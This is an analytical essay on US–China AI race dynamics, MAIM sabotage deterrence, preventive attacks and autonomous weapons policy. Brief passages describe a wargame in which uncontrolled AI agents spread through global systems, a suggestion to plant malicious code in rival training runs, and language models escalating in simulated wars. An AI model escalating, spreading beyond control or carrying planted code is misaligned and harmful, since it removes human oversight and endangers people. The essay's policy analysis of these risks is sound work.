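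They reply that verification need not be perfect. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (2025), a shorter version of their case, adds that the worse a race would be, the more doubt states will tolerate about whether a rival is complying. This is correct, but it helps most where governments already see great danger. If the United States put the danger of building superintelligence at 40%, it could accept a 40% chance that China was cheating, but if it put the danger at 2%, it could accept only a 2% chance. The risks of war and of a coup at home would raise these estimates, though a ruler who expected to control the system might not count a coup as a danger.

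Most governments would rather be conquered by people than destroyed by AI. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) treats the two as equally bad in its model and warns that this simplification may understate the temptation to race. The simplification can also overstate it. If subjugation were only half as bad as loss of control, the United States in the paper's example would see a 20% chance of subjugation as no worse than a 10% chance of loss of control.

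If superintelligence would not bring a decisive advantage, the pressure that makes rivals race when both would rather slow down would be much weaker, and so would the case for racing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that coming second would then be far less frightening, and that a state has no urgent need to race if its rivals aren't racing.

### Does a greater danger make restraint more likely?

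In a nuclear standoff, a state that does not attack can expect to survive, so the more destructive a war would be, the more reason it has to hold back. Tan (2025) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that this logic fails once an AI race is under way, because waiting does not protect a state from its rival's mistakes.

Suppose the first state to deploy AGI spends 10 on deployment and gains 100 if the system is safe. The system has an 80% chance of being safe, and otherwise causes a disaster in which each state loses 500. Deploying first is worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 500 − 10 = −30. Letting the rival deploy first is worth −0.2 × 500 = −100, so deploying first is better by 70. If each state would lose 5,000 instead, the payoffs are −930 and −1,000, and the difference is still 70. The size of the disaster doesn't affect the difference because each state faces the same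 expected loss from it whoever deploys first. Tan calls the conditions in which a state deploys despite expecting a loss the "suicide region", and shows that this region grows as the disaster gets worse.

The example compares going first with going second and leaves out the possibility that neither state deploys. It matches the right-hand column of the RAND table, where the rival is certain to race and *c* makes no difference. Tan accepts that the two models describe different stages, since Abraham and colleagues examine the choice before a race begins. A larger danger can therefore help prevent a race but do little to stop one that has already begun.

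Slowing down may help a leader even if its rival keeps going. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the danger depends on how advanced the leading system is, so a leader that slows down makes itself safer at once. If the rival is two years behind, a pause could also give the leader useful time for safety research. If the rival is a month behind and won't stop, the leader has only a month before the rival catches up.

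Tan suggests that states could weaken the incentive to race by agreeing to share the prize. In the RAND example, if the first state gave 20 of its 100 to the second, leaving them with 80 and 40, the threshold would halve from 16 to 8. But the winner would have to hand over that share after it had won, when the loser might have no means of forcing it to do so. The promise to share would therefore be just as hard to enforce as the promise to slow down that it is meant to support.

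### When the two sides disagree about the danger

Abraham and colleagues assume that both states see the same risks, but acknowledge that real governments may not. Experts disagree about these risks. Roussel and colleagues cite survey data from more than 2,700 AI researchers, between 38% and 51% of whom saw at least a 10% chance of outcomes such as permanent loss of human control.

Suppose one state thinks *c* is 30 and the other thinks it is 10. The less worried state races whatever its rival does. The more worried state would stay cautious if its rival did, but it does better by racing if its rival races, so one state's lower estimate is enough to make both race. Yet even the less worried state expects only 50 from the race, against 60 from mutual caution, so both would accept a binding agreement if one were available.

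Doubt about a rival's beliefs can also lead states to race. Suppose both states think *c* is 30, but each sees a 50% chance that its rival thinks *c* is only 10 and will therefore race. Each can then be at most 50% confident that the other will hold back, but needs to be 53% confident to hold back itself. Both therefore race, even though they agree about the danger. Talking may not resolve this doubt, because a state that warns its rival about AI risk might just be trying to slow the rival down.

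States may also disagree about who would build the safer system. If each state in Tan's example still gives its own system an 80% chance of being safe but its rival's only 60%, letting the rival go first is now worth −0.4 × 500 = −200, so the advantage of deploying first rises from 70 to 170. In this case, a worse disaster gives each state *more* reason to hurry. Tan finds the same reasoning among the heads of AI companies, who have justified racing by saying that their rivals would be less careful.

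At most one of the two states can be right that its system is safer than the other's. If one is right, it could reduce the danger by sharing its safety methods with its rival, as long as they did not also help the rival build a powerful system sooner.

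## Would a state attack a rival's AI programme?

A state that cannot trust its rival to slow down might try to stop it by force. Governments already break into each other's computers, so a cyberattack would be nothing new. A missile strike on a nuclear-armed rival's data centres would be a far bigger step, because it could start a nuclear war. The best-known proposal would use the threat of cyberattacks and missile strikes to deter states from racing to superintelligence.

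### Mutual sabotage as a deterrent

Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) in 2025 with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI. Under MAIM, states threaten to sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, in which neither nuclear power attacks because the other could still destroy it in return. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, explains that under nuclear deterrence states threaten to retaliate after an attack, while under MAIM they threaten to disable a project before it succeeds.

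A state would begin by spying on its rival's AI developers. If it found a threatening project, it would try mild measures first and escalate only if they failed. Delaney lists the options, starting with cyberattacks on training runs and data centres, then sabotage that is hard to trace, such as paying local criminals to cut fibre-optic cables. More extreme options are assassinating leading researchers and firing conventional missiles at data centres and the power grid. The last resort is nuclear weapons, used against AI infrastructure or set off high above the country so that the electromagnetic pulse would wreck electronics over a huge area.

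Hendrycks and Khoja argue that states will want to sabotage each other's projects whether or not anyone recommends it. They want governments to make sabotage more predictable by discussing in advance what would provoke it, accepting inspections, and not hardening their data centres in ways that rivals would see as a drastic escalation.

Delaney puts the chance that such threats or attacks will slow AI development by at least six months at about 25%. This estimate multiplies three personal judgements: a 70% chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to take away nearly all its power, a 60% chance that it would then do enough sabotage to cause such a delay, and a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. The first two imply a 42% chance of serious sabotage, but a lower chance of war, because Delaney considers cyberattacks far more likely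 than missile strikes.

### Knowing when to attack

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford argues that nuclear deterrence works partly because a nuclear attack is an unmistakable trigger for retaliation. AI progress has no obvious equivalent. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest using fully automated AI research as the trigger, meaning the point at which a huge fleet of AI systems designs the next generation without human help.

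The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* (2025) identifies two problems with this trigger. Automation increases gradually, so a state can approach the threshold in steps too small to justify an attack. Also, once research is fully automated, rivals may have very little time to respond. METR ran into the first problem when it tried to judge whether Anthropic had crossed its own threshold.

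Supporters of MAIM reply that vague threats can still deter. Delaney points out that nobody has defined exactly what a Russian jet would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, yet Russia would probably be bolder if it knew that nobody would shoot. Hendrycks and Khoja add that American generals have suggested they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons. The generals have never said how destructive it would have to be, and rivals seem unwilling to test the threat. But everyone can see a jet cross a border or a city lose power, while a government watching a rival's AI research would first have to work out whether anything had happened.

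Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, doubts that intelligence on a rival's progress would ever be reliable enough to justify starting a war. In an earlier RAND critique of MAIM, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) feared that each side would watch the other with near paranoia, making a disastrous misreading more likely. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that poor intelligence makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. That is true, but a public threat adds some danger, because a leader who has promised to act will find it harder to wait when the evidence is ambiguous.

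Inspections would help, and the proposal's supporters hope that the threat of sabotage will persuade rivals to accept them. MIRI considers this circular, because if a state can't tell whether its rival has crossed a line, threatening to punish the crossing gives it little leverage to demand inspections. The state could instead threaten targets unrelated to dangerous AI, but states have good reason to resist that kind of blackmail.

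MIRI would rather draw the line much earlier, for example at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. A chip factory is much easier to find than a new algorithm. The drawback is that the world would wait longer for some of the benefits of advanced AI.

### Could sabotage stop a project?

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the most advanced AI projects are easy to disrupt today. They need billions of dollars' worth of chips, in data centres so large and hot that developers can't easily put them underground. Most AI companies have weak security, and the supply chain for the best chips is fragile. A government could combine its AI work into one project under tight security, but Katzke and Futerman point out that this project would be easier to destroy in a single attack.

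Critics expect sabotage to delay a project rather than end it. MIRI notes that developers who discover tampering in a training run can go back to an earlier version of the model. Even Stuxnet, a computer worm that wrecked Iranian uranium centrifuges before experts identified it in 2010, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. Mazarr adds that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons.

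Sabotage may also get harder over time. *Against racing to AGI* predicts that better algorithms, better hardware and methods for spreading training across many sites will eventually let developers advance AI without large data centres. If so, the threat of sabotage could weaken just as AI becomes more dangerous.

A state might be able to sabotage a rival's AI programme without destroying anything. Delaney suggests that China could plant malicious code in American training runs, or just claim to have done so. The United States might then be afraid to use its own models in military systems, which would make it harder to turn a lead in AI into military dominance.

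The threat of sabotage may not deter a rival from pursuing an AI project, even if the sabotage would be effective. Rehman and colleagues argue that a state that gives in to the threat loses its project, which is roughly what it would lose in an attack. Suppose a project costs 10 and is worth 100 if it succeeds. If an attack is certain but would harm only the project, the state should go ahead unless the attack has more than a 90% chance of stopping the project. If the attack would also do 50 of damage elsewhere, any chance above 40% is enough to deter the state. But wider damage makes the attack look much more like the start of a war.

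Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM could be useful even if a rival continues its AI programme. The threat of sabotage could steer the rival away from the riskiest methods and force it to spend money on defence. If the rival refused to negotiate after several warnings, other states would have better evidence that it was seeking dominance.

### Retaliation and the temptation to sprint

Suppose a state thinks that its rival's project has a 50% chance of leaving it at the rival's mercy. It values that outcome at −100 and a nuclear war at −200. A missile strike that cut the 50% chance to 30% would be worthwhile only if the risk of the strike leading to nuclear war was below about 12%. A cyberattack that cut the chance to 45% would be worthwhile only if the risk was below about 3%. These numbers are invented, but they show why a state might choose a weak form of sabotage over a strong one. If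 it thinks a cyberattack carries almost no risk of nuclear war, the attack is worthwhile even if it delays the rival only slightly.

Delaney notes that nuclear-armed rivals have so far avoided major direct wars, and that China would have reason to expect fierce retaliation for strikes on American soil. The United States might also think China was bluffing, since China has issued many "final warnings" with little consequence. Starting with mild sabotage could show that China was serious while leaving time to negotiate.

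Rendall and colleagues warn that secret sabotage is dangerous because a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that a cyberattack had compromised its systems. Both sides might then expect to win. This is Fearon's problem of private information, and the attacker can't correct its rival's mistake without revealing the sabotage.

Gradual escalation also gives the target time to finish building superintelligence. Mazarr and the other RAND critics argued that a state could prevent an attack if it reached superintelligence first. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put the time from fully automated research to superintelligence at months to years, although David Abecassis, another critic, thinks it could be days or weeks. Suppose this transition takes six months, the rival's spies need two months to notice, and each of five increasingly severe kinds of sabotage takes a month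 to try. The target would finish just as the rival reached the fifth. A state that foresees this has a reason to skip the milder steps, which are meant to prevent a war.

Katzke and Futerman consider how a state could race without provoking an attack. It might hide its progress, which would require extreme secrecy. Or its rival might decide not to attack because it thought it could win the race, but the race would then be so close that neither side would have time to spare for safety.

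MAIM has its own commitment problem. A state that leaves its data centres exposed has to trust its rival to sabotage only dangerous projects, and not to use sabotage to get ahead. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a TIME article by the three people who proposed MAIM, described it as a way to maintain strategic advantage and urged the United States to expand its ability to carry out cyberattacks. Chinese officials could reasonably conclude that Washington wanted to restrain China's projects while continuing its own. Delaney thinks restraint would have to apply to both sides, because the United States would probably escalate if China sabotaged American AI while racing ahead with its own.

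### The leader may have more reason to attack

MAIM is mostly about a state that attacks because it is falling behind. In the working paper *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, however, Burdette and Demelash (2025) consider three scenarios and judge that a state is more likely to start a preventive war to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining a monopoly. They judge war unlikely in absolute terms.

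Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, a newsletter by a co-founder of Anthropic, quotes the framework's four variables: the kind of power shift leaders expect, how well different preventive measures would work, what a state would lose by taking them, and whether leaders consider conflict with the rival inevitable. That conflict could be a war or excessive demands from a stronger rival.

These variables suggest why the leader might be more dangerous. A state that is behind would be attacking a strong rival over a threat that may never materialise. A state that already has AGI knows the technology works, and might use it to build better cyberweapons and defences. In the example above, if those defences made nuclear retaliation less likely, the leader might risk a strike that the other state would not.

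*Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, a later abstract of the research, repeats that war is unlikely. But it now refers to preventive *attacks*, instead of preventive war, when it says that they are more likely to preserve a monopoly than to prevent one. Attacks include cyberattacks and limited strikes that never lead to war, so the new wording is compatible with a low risk of war and a much higher risk of sabotage.

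A leader that might attack a rival to preserve its monopoly on AGI also can't credibly promise to tolerate a second AGI. The rival therefore has more reason to attack before the leader builds the first.

The United States was the only state with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949. It did not attack the Soviet Union to preserve that monopoly, although some Americans argued for preventive war. This is only one case, and AI, unlike atomic bombs, might help to develop better versions of itself.

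According to Clark, the researchers think attacks are most likely if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they expect that whichever state builds it first will keep its lead. Advisers who explain how powerful AI could become might help a government prepare, but might also make it more willing to attack.

### What happened with nuclear programmes

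RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* uses the history of nuclear proliferation to study when leaders might attack a rival's AI programme. It finds that uncertainty about AGI could increase the pressure for preventive action, but could also discourage leaders from taking great risks when they can't tell how large or close the danger is.

American leaders faced a similar choice over China. In 1963 President John Kennedy sent Averell Harriman to Moscow, partly to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would help stop China's nuclear programme or accept American action against it. Khrushchev showed no interest. In September 1964 President Lyndon Johnson and his senior advisers decided against an unprovoked American attack, and China tested its first bomb the following month. A State Department analysis had concluded that a small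 Chinese arsenal would not change the balance of power enough to justify an attack.

American intelligence had also wrongly expected the first Chinese bomb to use plutonium. It used enriched uranium, so an attack based on the American assessment might have failed to stop it. The case shows that a great power can tolerate a hostile rival's new weapon, but the United States did so because it expected to stay far stronger. A state that expected its rival to become dominant would not have that reason for restraint.

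In 1969 the Soviet Union apparently considered attacking China, which already had nuclear weapons. After deadly clashes on the border, a Soviet diplomat asked an American official how the United States would react to a strike on Chinese nuclear sites. The Soviet Union never carried out the strike, but this doesn't prove that China's small arsenal deterred an attack, because Moscow may only have wanted to frighten Beijing into negotiating.

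In June 1981 Israel attacked Iraq, which had no nuclear weapons, and destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad, before it began operating. Iraq then built a secret programme to enrich uranium, and inspectors discovered its full extent only after the Gulf War of 1991. Historians disagree about whether the reactor would ever have produced material for a bomb, so nobody knows how much time Israel gained. The raid showed that a successful attack can push a programme into hiding. That would be a serious problem for MAIM, which relies on rivals being able to see each other's projects.

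In June 2025 Israel bombed Iranian nuclear sites and killed several nuclear scientists. The United States then struck the enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz and a nuclear complex at Isfahan. American estimates of the delay to Iran's nuclear programme ranged from a few months to about two years. International inspectors could no longer verify the location of more than 400 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to this campaign. The campaign fits the idea of attacking before a rival succeeds, but it is a weaker guide to conflict between the United States and China because Iran had no nuclear weapons with which to retaliate.

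In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its conflict with the United States. Because the conflict was already under way, the attacks are weak evidence of whether a state would start one to stop a rival's AI.

Neither Iraq nor Iran could threaten nuclear retaliation when its nuclear programme was attacked, but the United States and China could each destroy the other's cities. AI programmes may also recover faster than nuclear ones, because a state can copy an AI model to another site before an attack but has to rebuild destroyed centrifuges. It would still need enough chips to run the copy.

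### Simulated crises

In RAND's Day After AGI exercises, players advise the US president during an AI crisis. Each exercise lasts two hours and has 10 to 16 participants. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes runs in which the players took the roles of senior members of the National Security Council. They first faced a massive cyberattack from an unknown source. About a week later in the game, they learned that AI agents beyond anyone's control had caused it and were spreading through computer systems around the world.

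RAND ran this scenario four times with different players. The players' preferred responses depended heavily on whether they blamed China, terrorists, a rogue AI or someone else, and the responses were often incompatible. The players wanted a way to identify the attacker quickly, backup systems for critical infrastructure, and a response plan prepared in advance. Many doubted that the government could respond effectively with its current capabilities.

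These results complicate one argument for MAIM. Hendrycks and Khoja say that sabotage can deter even if the victim never learns who did it, because the risk of losing the project is enough. But the victim still has to decide how to respond, and the exercises suggest that it might blame the wrong state or treat an accident caused by AI as an act of war.

Another scenario, "Two Moonshots", tested reactions to a race. In the version described in RAND's *Infinite Potential* report, players learned that China had decided to spend $200 billion on a programme to achieve AGI within 12 months. Later, a leading American company said it had reached AGI and asked for government support. The players focused on understanding AI developments at home and abroad, building the government's capacity to do so, and working out how it should deal with private companies.

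MIRI's analysis describes other tabletop exercises in which the United States and China often secretly sabotaged each other's AI projects. Both kept making progress, but more slowly. The analysis reports no game yet in which espionage, cyberattacks or even military strikes stopped AI development altogether, but cautions that the sample was small. A game also can't recreate the pressure on a leader who might cause a real nuclear war.

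*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), written by Jacob Stokes for the Center for a New American Security, recommends that the US government use a simulated crisis to work out when and how it might intervene to keep China from building AGI. Stokes wants Washington to consider even preventive strikes on Chinese data centres if China makes a surprise breakthrough. The idea of attacking a nuclear-armed rival's AI programme has thus reached mainstream American policy debate, although a think tank's recommendation is not government policy.

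### Restraint and resilience

Mazarr proposes an alternative to MAIM called Resilient Equilibrium. It assumes that superintelligence will develop through many small steps and will reach some fields much earlier than others, so no single moment will give one state total dominance. Mazarr thinks Chinese experts see the competition similarly and do not currently expect a sudden and profound disadvantage.

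Under the plan, the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. The United States would also improve its intelligence on AI progress and risks, and keep investing to avoid falling far behind. Most importantly, it would strengthen its defences, for example by dispersing and protecting data centres, keeping backups, and preparing essential services to work through disruption.

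Mazarr accepts that promises alone would not be enough, because the United States and China trust each other too little. Resilience is more useful because it works even if the rival breaks its promises. An attack is less tempting if the attacker expects it to fail and to bring retaliation. But the aim of not falling behind is harder to reconcile with restraint, since China could see American investment as an attempt to pull ahead and speed up in response.

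*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes a similar approach. It draws on developments that made the superpowers' nuclear rivalry more stable during the Cold War, such as second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a first attack. Under the "rideout" strategy, the United States would make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's new AI-enabled weapons. It would try to keep its options open and avoid disaster however AI developed.

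Frelinger and Mueller's strategy could make both sides less afraid of a sudden attack. They do not aim to win the race or to slow progress towards AGI, and their strategy would not by itself give developers more time to make their systems safe.

Both plans depend partly on hardening AI infrastructure, while MAIM depends on keeping it vulnerable. If superintelligence can't give one state lasting dominance, hardening is probably safer, because a rival has less need to attack and an attack would achieve less. But if superintelligence can give such dominance, a state with well-protected data centres might build it without interference. Its rival could no longer rely on cyberattacks or small-scale sabotage to stop it, and would have to choose between accepting the danger and launching a much larger attack.

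## How could robot forces and autonomous weapons make restraint harder?

If robots did most of the factory work, a state with better AI could turn it into military strength much sooner, and its rival would have less time to catch up or negotiate. This would weaken one reason to doubt that better AI would cause a sudden power shift, namely that factories are slow. Robots could also do more of the fighting, which would put fewer soldiers at risk and speed up combat. Both changes could make a war easier to start.

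An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Robot forces don't have to be autonomous. A drone that a pilot steers by radio isn't, though new software could make it autonomous.

### Robots that build robots

An ordinary weapons factory makes roughly the same number of weapons each year, so a head start matters less as time passes. Suppose two states each build 10,000 robots a year, and one starts a year before the other. After its second year, the leader has twice as many robots as its rival (20,000 against 10,000), but after its tenth year it has only 11% more (100,000 against 90,000).

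If robots could build more robots, output would grow with the number already at work. A state with a one-year lead would then have twice its rival's force if output doubled every year, and four times if it doubled every six months. This ratio would stay the same while both kept growing at that pace. It equals 2 to the power of *L* ÷ *D*, where *L* is the length of the lead and *D* is the doubling time.

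The earlier example of a declining state can show whether such a lead might cause a war. Suppose the two states start with equal forces, one begins robot production a year before the other, and each state's chance of winning a war equals its share of the robots. As before, the late starter's losses from war are 2, and fighting immediately is worth 3 to it.

| Doubling time | Leader's force, as a multiple of its rival's | Late starter's chance of winning after a year | Most it can get by waiting | Result |
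|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four years | 1.2 | 46% | 3.3 | Peace |
| One year | 2 | 33% | 2.2 | War |
| Six months | 4 | 20% | 1 | War |

The bargain fails if the doubling time is shorter than about two years and two months. But if the late starter's losses from war were 6 instead of 2, the bargain would keep the peace in all three cases.

The late starter could also shorten the lead by copying its rival. If it began production three months after the leader instead of twelve, the leader's edge would be only 19% with yearly doubling, too little to cause a war in this example. With doubling every six months, the edge would be 41%, and the late starter would still fight.

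In practice, a shortage of motors, batteries, chips or electricity would soon limit robot production. If suppliers could deliver batteries for only 40,000 robots a year, output that began at 10,000 a year and doubled annually would stop growing after two years. A rival might also cut off supplies. In the opinion essay *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race*, Ferguson (2026) warns that the West depends on a drone industry dominated by China and other potential adversaries.

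Armed forces also have to learn to use what the factories make. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper published by OpenAI, includes interviews with senior national security figures. One of them, the former US navy secretary Richard Danzig, compared a force that could not absorb AI to someone at a feast with a wired jaw. He thought AI's effect on the military would depend mainly on how well the military absorbed it.

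Robots would also have to be very reliable to build copies of themselves without human help. If a robot got each step right 96% of the time, and its errors were independent, it would finish a 50-step job without an error only 13% of the time, so a person would still have to catch the mistakes. Repetitive steps are easier to automate, and fixed robot arms have welded and painted cars for decades.

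### What factories already produce

Drone production can grow quickly even without robots that build robots. Ferguson reports that Ukraine makes and uses 10,000 to 20,000 drones a day and expects to build ten million in 2026. By his figures, Ukraine carried out more than 800,000 successful drone strikes in 2025, an average of about 67,000 a month, and hit 180,000 Russian targets in May 2026 alone. If both figures count the same thing, the May total was about 2.7 times the 2025 monthly average. Many of these numbers come from Ukrainian officials, who have an interest in reporting high numbers.

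He expects Chinese manufacturers to produce 8 to 15 million drones in 2026. An American plan from December 2025 aimed for 300,000 military drones by 2027, about 3% of what Ukraine hopes to build in a year. The comparison with China exaggerates the military gap, because the Chinese figure includes civilian drones.

The Pentagon is trying to catch up. In September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command that would put the military's drone projects under one headquarters. A memo obtained for *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) sets 1 October 2027 as the date for the command's first operational capability. Its mission includes "winning the cost exchange", which means making weapons that cost less than the enemy spends to stop them or loses when they hit.

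China has more factories, while the United States, in Ferguson's view, has the world's leading AI industry and far more recent experience of war. Each government could therefore believe that its rival is about to pull ahead, and that belief is enough to give it a motive for preventive war.

### Do drones help the attacker or the defender?

A larger robot force is less threatening if it can't overcome a smaller one. In Ukraine, drones seem to have helped the side holding its ground. Ferguson describes a front line that has become a zone 20 miles wide, where people often survive only minutes. Ukraine defends it with electronic warfare and "drone walls", in which thousands of coordinated drones find and strike attackers. Russia has a far larger population and economy, but Ferguson writes that it can no longer advance.

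Under an old military rule of thumb, an attacker needs about three times the defender's strength. If that rule applied to robots, a one-year lead would be enough for a successful attack if forces doubled every six months, but not if they doubled every year.

Jervis argued that the security dilemma almost disappears when defence has the advantage and states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. Drones may give defence the advantage, but states can't tell whether they are defensive or offensive, because a drone that can stop an advance can also support one. Ukraine's longer-range drones can also hit targets up to 1,000 miles away.

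Ukraine's success may not be a good guide to other wars either. Ferguson attributes much of it to Russian incompetence, and thinks that tens of thousands of coordinated drones a day could have helped the United States destroy most of Iran's military assets in their recent war. He expects AI systems running in huge data centres to give major powers an advantage, so he rejects the view that the war showed that drones favour small countries. No war has yet tested his claim, because no two states have fought each other with large AI-controlled drone forces.

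Countermeasures could reduce the value of a lead in drones. In November 2026 Hegseth issued guidance that aims to speed up the purchase of counter-drone weapons (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). Some countermeasures also encourage autonomy. Jamming can cut the radio link between a drone and its pilot, which gives both sides a reason to build drones that can find and attack targets without a pilot.

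### Civilian machines with military uses

Governments judge each other's intentions partly by counting weapons, and robots make the count less informative. A crop-inspection drone has motors, cameras and navigation software that a military drone also needs. Soldiers in Ukraine have turned hobby drones into bombers by attaching grenades. Chinese companies compete to stage the largest drone displays. Ferguson notes that some displays have exceeded 30,000 coordinated drones, and believes that China leads the world in software for controlling swarms.

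Suppose a country has a million delivery robots and could convert a tenth of them for war within a week, mostly by changing their software. A neighbour would have to plan for 100,000 extra military robots, even if nobody intended to convert any. In the earlier example of a hidden weapons programme, the declining state attacked if it thought the chance of a programme was above about 26%. Inspecting a robot factory would not lower a state's estimate of that chance if a peaceful factory looked the same as one preparing for war.

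Quick conversion could also revive the gunslingers' problem. If both countries could convert their robots in a week, the one that started three days early would briefly have a large advantage, so each would have reason to start at the first sign of a crisis.

Converting civilian robots into weapons often takes more than a software change. Consumer drones usually lack radios that resist jamming, and a delivery robot is little use as a weapon without explosives or a gun. A stock of small warheads may therefore be better evidence of a state's plans than the number of drones it owns, although Ferguson lists explosives among the components that are relatively easy to conceal. Good military AI also needs data from real combat. Ferguson considers China severely short of such data, largely because it has not fought a war since 1979.

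### Fewer soldiers at risk

Leaders prefer a settlement to a war partly because war kills their soldiers. The experts whom Pruet and colleagues interviewed warned that AI could reduce the political damage leaders suffer from going to war and make "riskless warfare" seem normal.

In the earlier dispute over a province, both states preferred any division that gave A between 50 and 70 to a war. If robots reduced A's war losses from 10 to 2, A would reject anything below 58. The bargaining range would shrink, but a deal would still be possible.

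The narrower range leaves less room for mistakes. Suppose B thinks its chance of winning is 55% when it is 40%, and so refuses to give A more than 55. Before robots reduced A's expected losses from war, the two could still have agreed on a figure between 50 and 55. Once A has robots and insists on at least 58, no figure is acceptable to both.

Lowering the cost of war also makes preventive attacks more likely. In the power-shift example, cutting it from 6 to 2 was enough to make the declining state fight.

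The experts' warning is a judgement, and Russia's war in Ukraine suggests that some leaders will accept enormous losses of human soldiers. Ferguson puts Russian losses at 35,000 soldiers a month, against about 29,000 new recruits. Robots might affect the decision to start a war more in countries where voters can punish the government for casualties. In other countries, they might have more effect later in a war, by letting the government keep fighting after it runs out of recruits.

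Robots would not prevent the other harms of war. Ukrainian drone strikes have damaged Russia's oil industry badly enough to force fuel rationing, and a war between the United States and China could still end with nuclear attacks on their cities.

Governments may also find it easier to forgive the loss of a machine than of a crew. In June 2019 Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone. President Donald Trump approved strikes in response, then cancelled them, saying that an attack expected to kill 150 people would not be proportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft.

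That same tolerance could weaken promises to allies. The American soldiers stationed in West Berlin during the Cold War could not have held off the Soviet army, but their deaths would have made it very hard for the United States to stay out of the war. Their presence was a costly signal, an act that reveals a state's intentions or changes its incentives because the state sacrifices or risks something by doing it. A garrison of robots would be a much weaker signal, because an attacker could destroy it and still hope that the United States would not fight.

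### Combat at machine speed

Trump said he called off the 2019 strikes on Iran ten minutes before they were due. Leaders might have less time than that to call off an attack in a battle between automated forces.

Suppose a defender detects 10,000 drones 10 kilometres away, approaching at 150 kilometres an hour. They will arrive in four minutes. An operator who needs ten seconds to approve each target can approve 24 in that time, so the defender would need more than 400 operators. Ferguson argues that only AI-enabled defences could counter an attack on this scale.

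Two states might both prefer that a human approve every strike. But if one of them drops that rule, the other could lose a battle by keeping it, so each has a reason to drop it first. This is another prisoner's dilemma. Each side's preparations for fast combat make the other's promise to keep human approval harder to believe.

Automated forces might also react to each other in ways nobody intended. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, warn that the speed, autonomy and unpredictability of military AI could create new paths to escalation. Something roughly similar happened in financial markets on 6 May 2010, when automated trading contributed to a sudden plunge in American share prices. An exchange helped stop the plunge by pausing all trading in a major futures market for five seconds. No authority could impose such a pause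 on the armed forces of two states.

Some experiments have put language models in charge of imaginary countries. In a 2024 study by Rivera and colleagues, described by Fujimoto and Benz, all five models tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly, although peaceful actions were more common overall. In 2025, Xu and colleagues found dangerous behaviour in 12 newer models, and better reasoning did not prevent it. Much more capable models have since replaced all of these, and how a model behaves as a head of state is poor evidence of how a system that guides drones would behave.

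An outsider might also try to provoke a war by deceiving the machines. In a letter about the Pentagon's autonomous weapons policy, US Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked how the department would prevent foreign manipulation designed to cause friendly fire or civilian harm.

Machines could make war less prone to accidents in some ways. They don't panic or get tired, and a commander with only robots in danger can risk taking a second look before shooting. But a system that has a tenth of a human operator's error rate and makes a hundred times as many decisions will still make ten times as many errors. Machines running identical software could also all make the same mistake.

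One compromise is to let machines shoot down incoming drones and missiles without approval, but require a human decision before any strike on enemy territory. That would leave people time to check the decisions that are most likely to start a war if they are wrong. Decisions about launching nuclear weapons, where a mistake would be worst, raise further problems.

### Law and policy

No treaty specifically limits autonomous weapons. States have discussed them for more than ten years under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 parties and decides by consensus, so any one party can block an agreement.

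The drafting of a text in September 2026 showed how much power reluctant states can have. *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (Tan, 2026), a Xinhua report, relays a *Washington Post* account that American and Russian diplomats had several safeguards removed on the last day of expert talks. One would have required autonomous weapons to behave predictably and reliably, and another would have required humans to review targets identified by AI before an attack. Each of the two countries brought about ten lawyers, and smaller delegations struggled to keep up with the changes.

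In November a five-day review conference in Geneva considered whether to start negotiating a binding agreement on autonomous weapons. According to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported such an agreement or were open to negotiating one. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that the existing laws of war already covered these weapons.

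Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, recounts how the majority kept making concessions to win the two countries over. By two o'clock on the final morning, the draft no longer promised a treaty, only to "negotiate" some kind of instrument that would include prohibitions and restrictions. Russia still objected. An hour and a half later, the draft said "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions.

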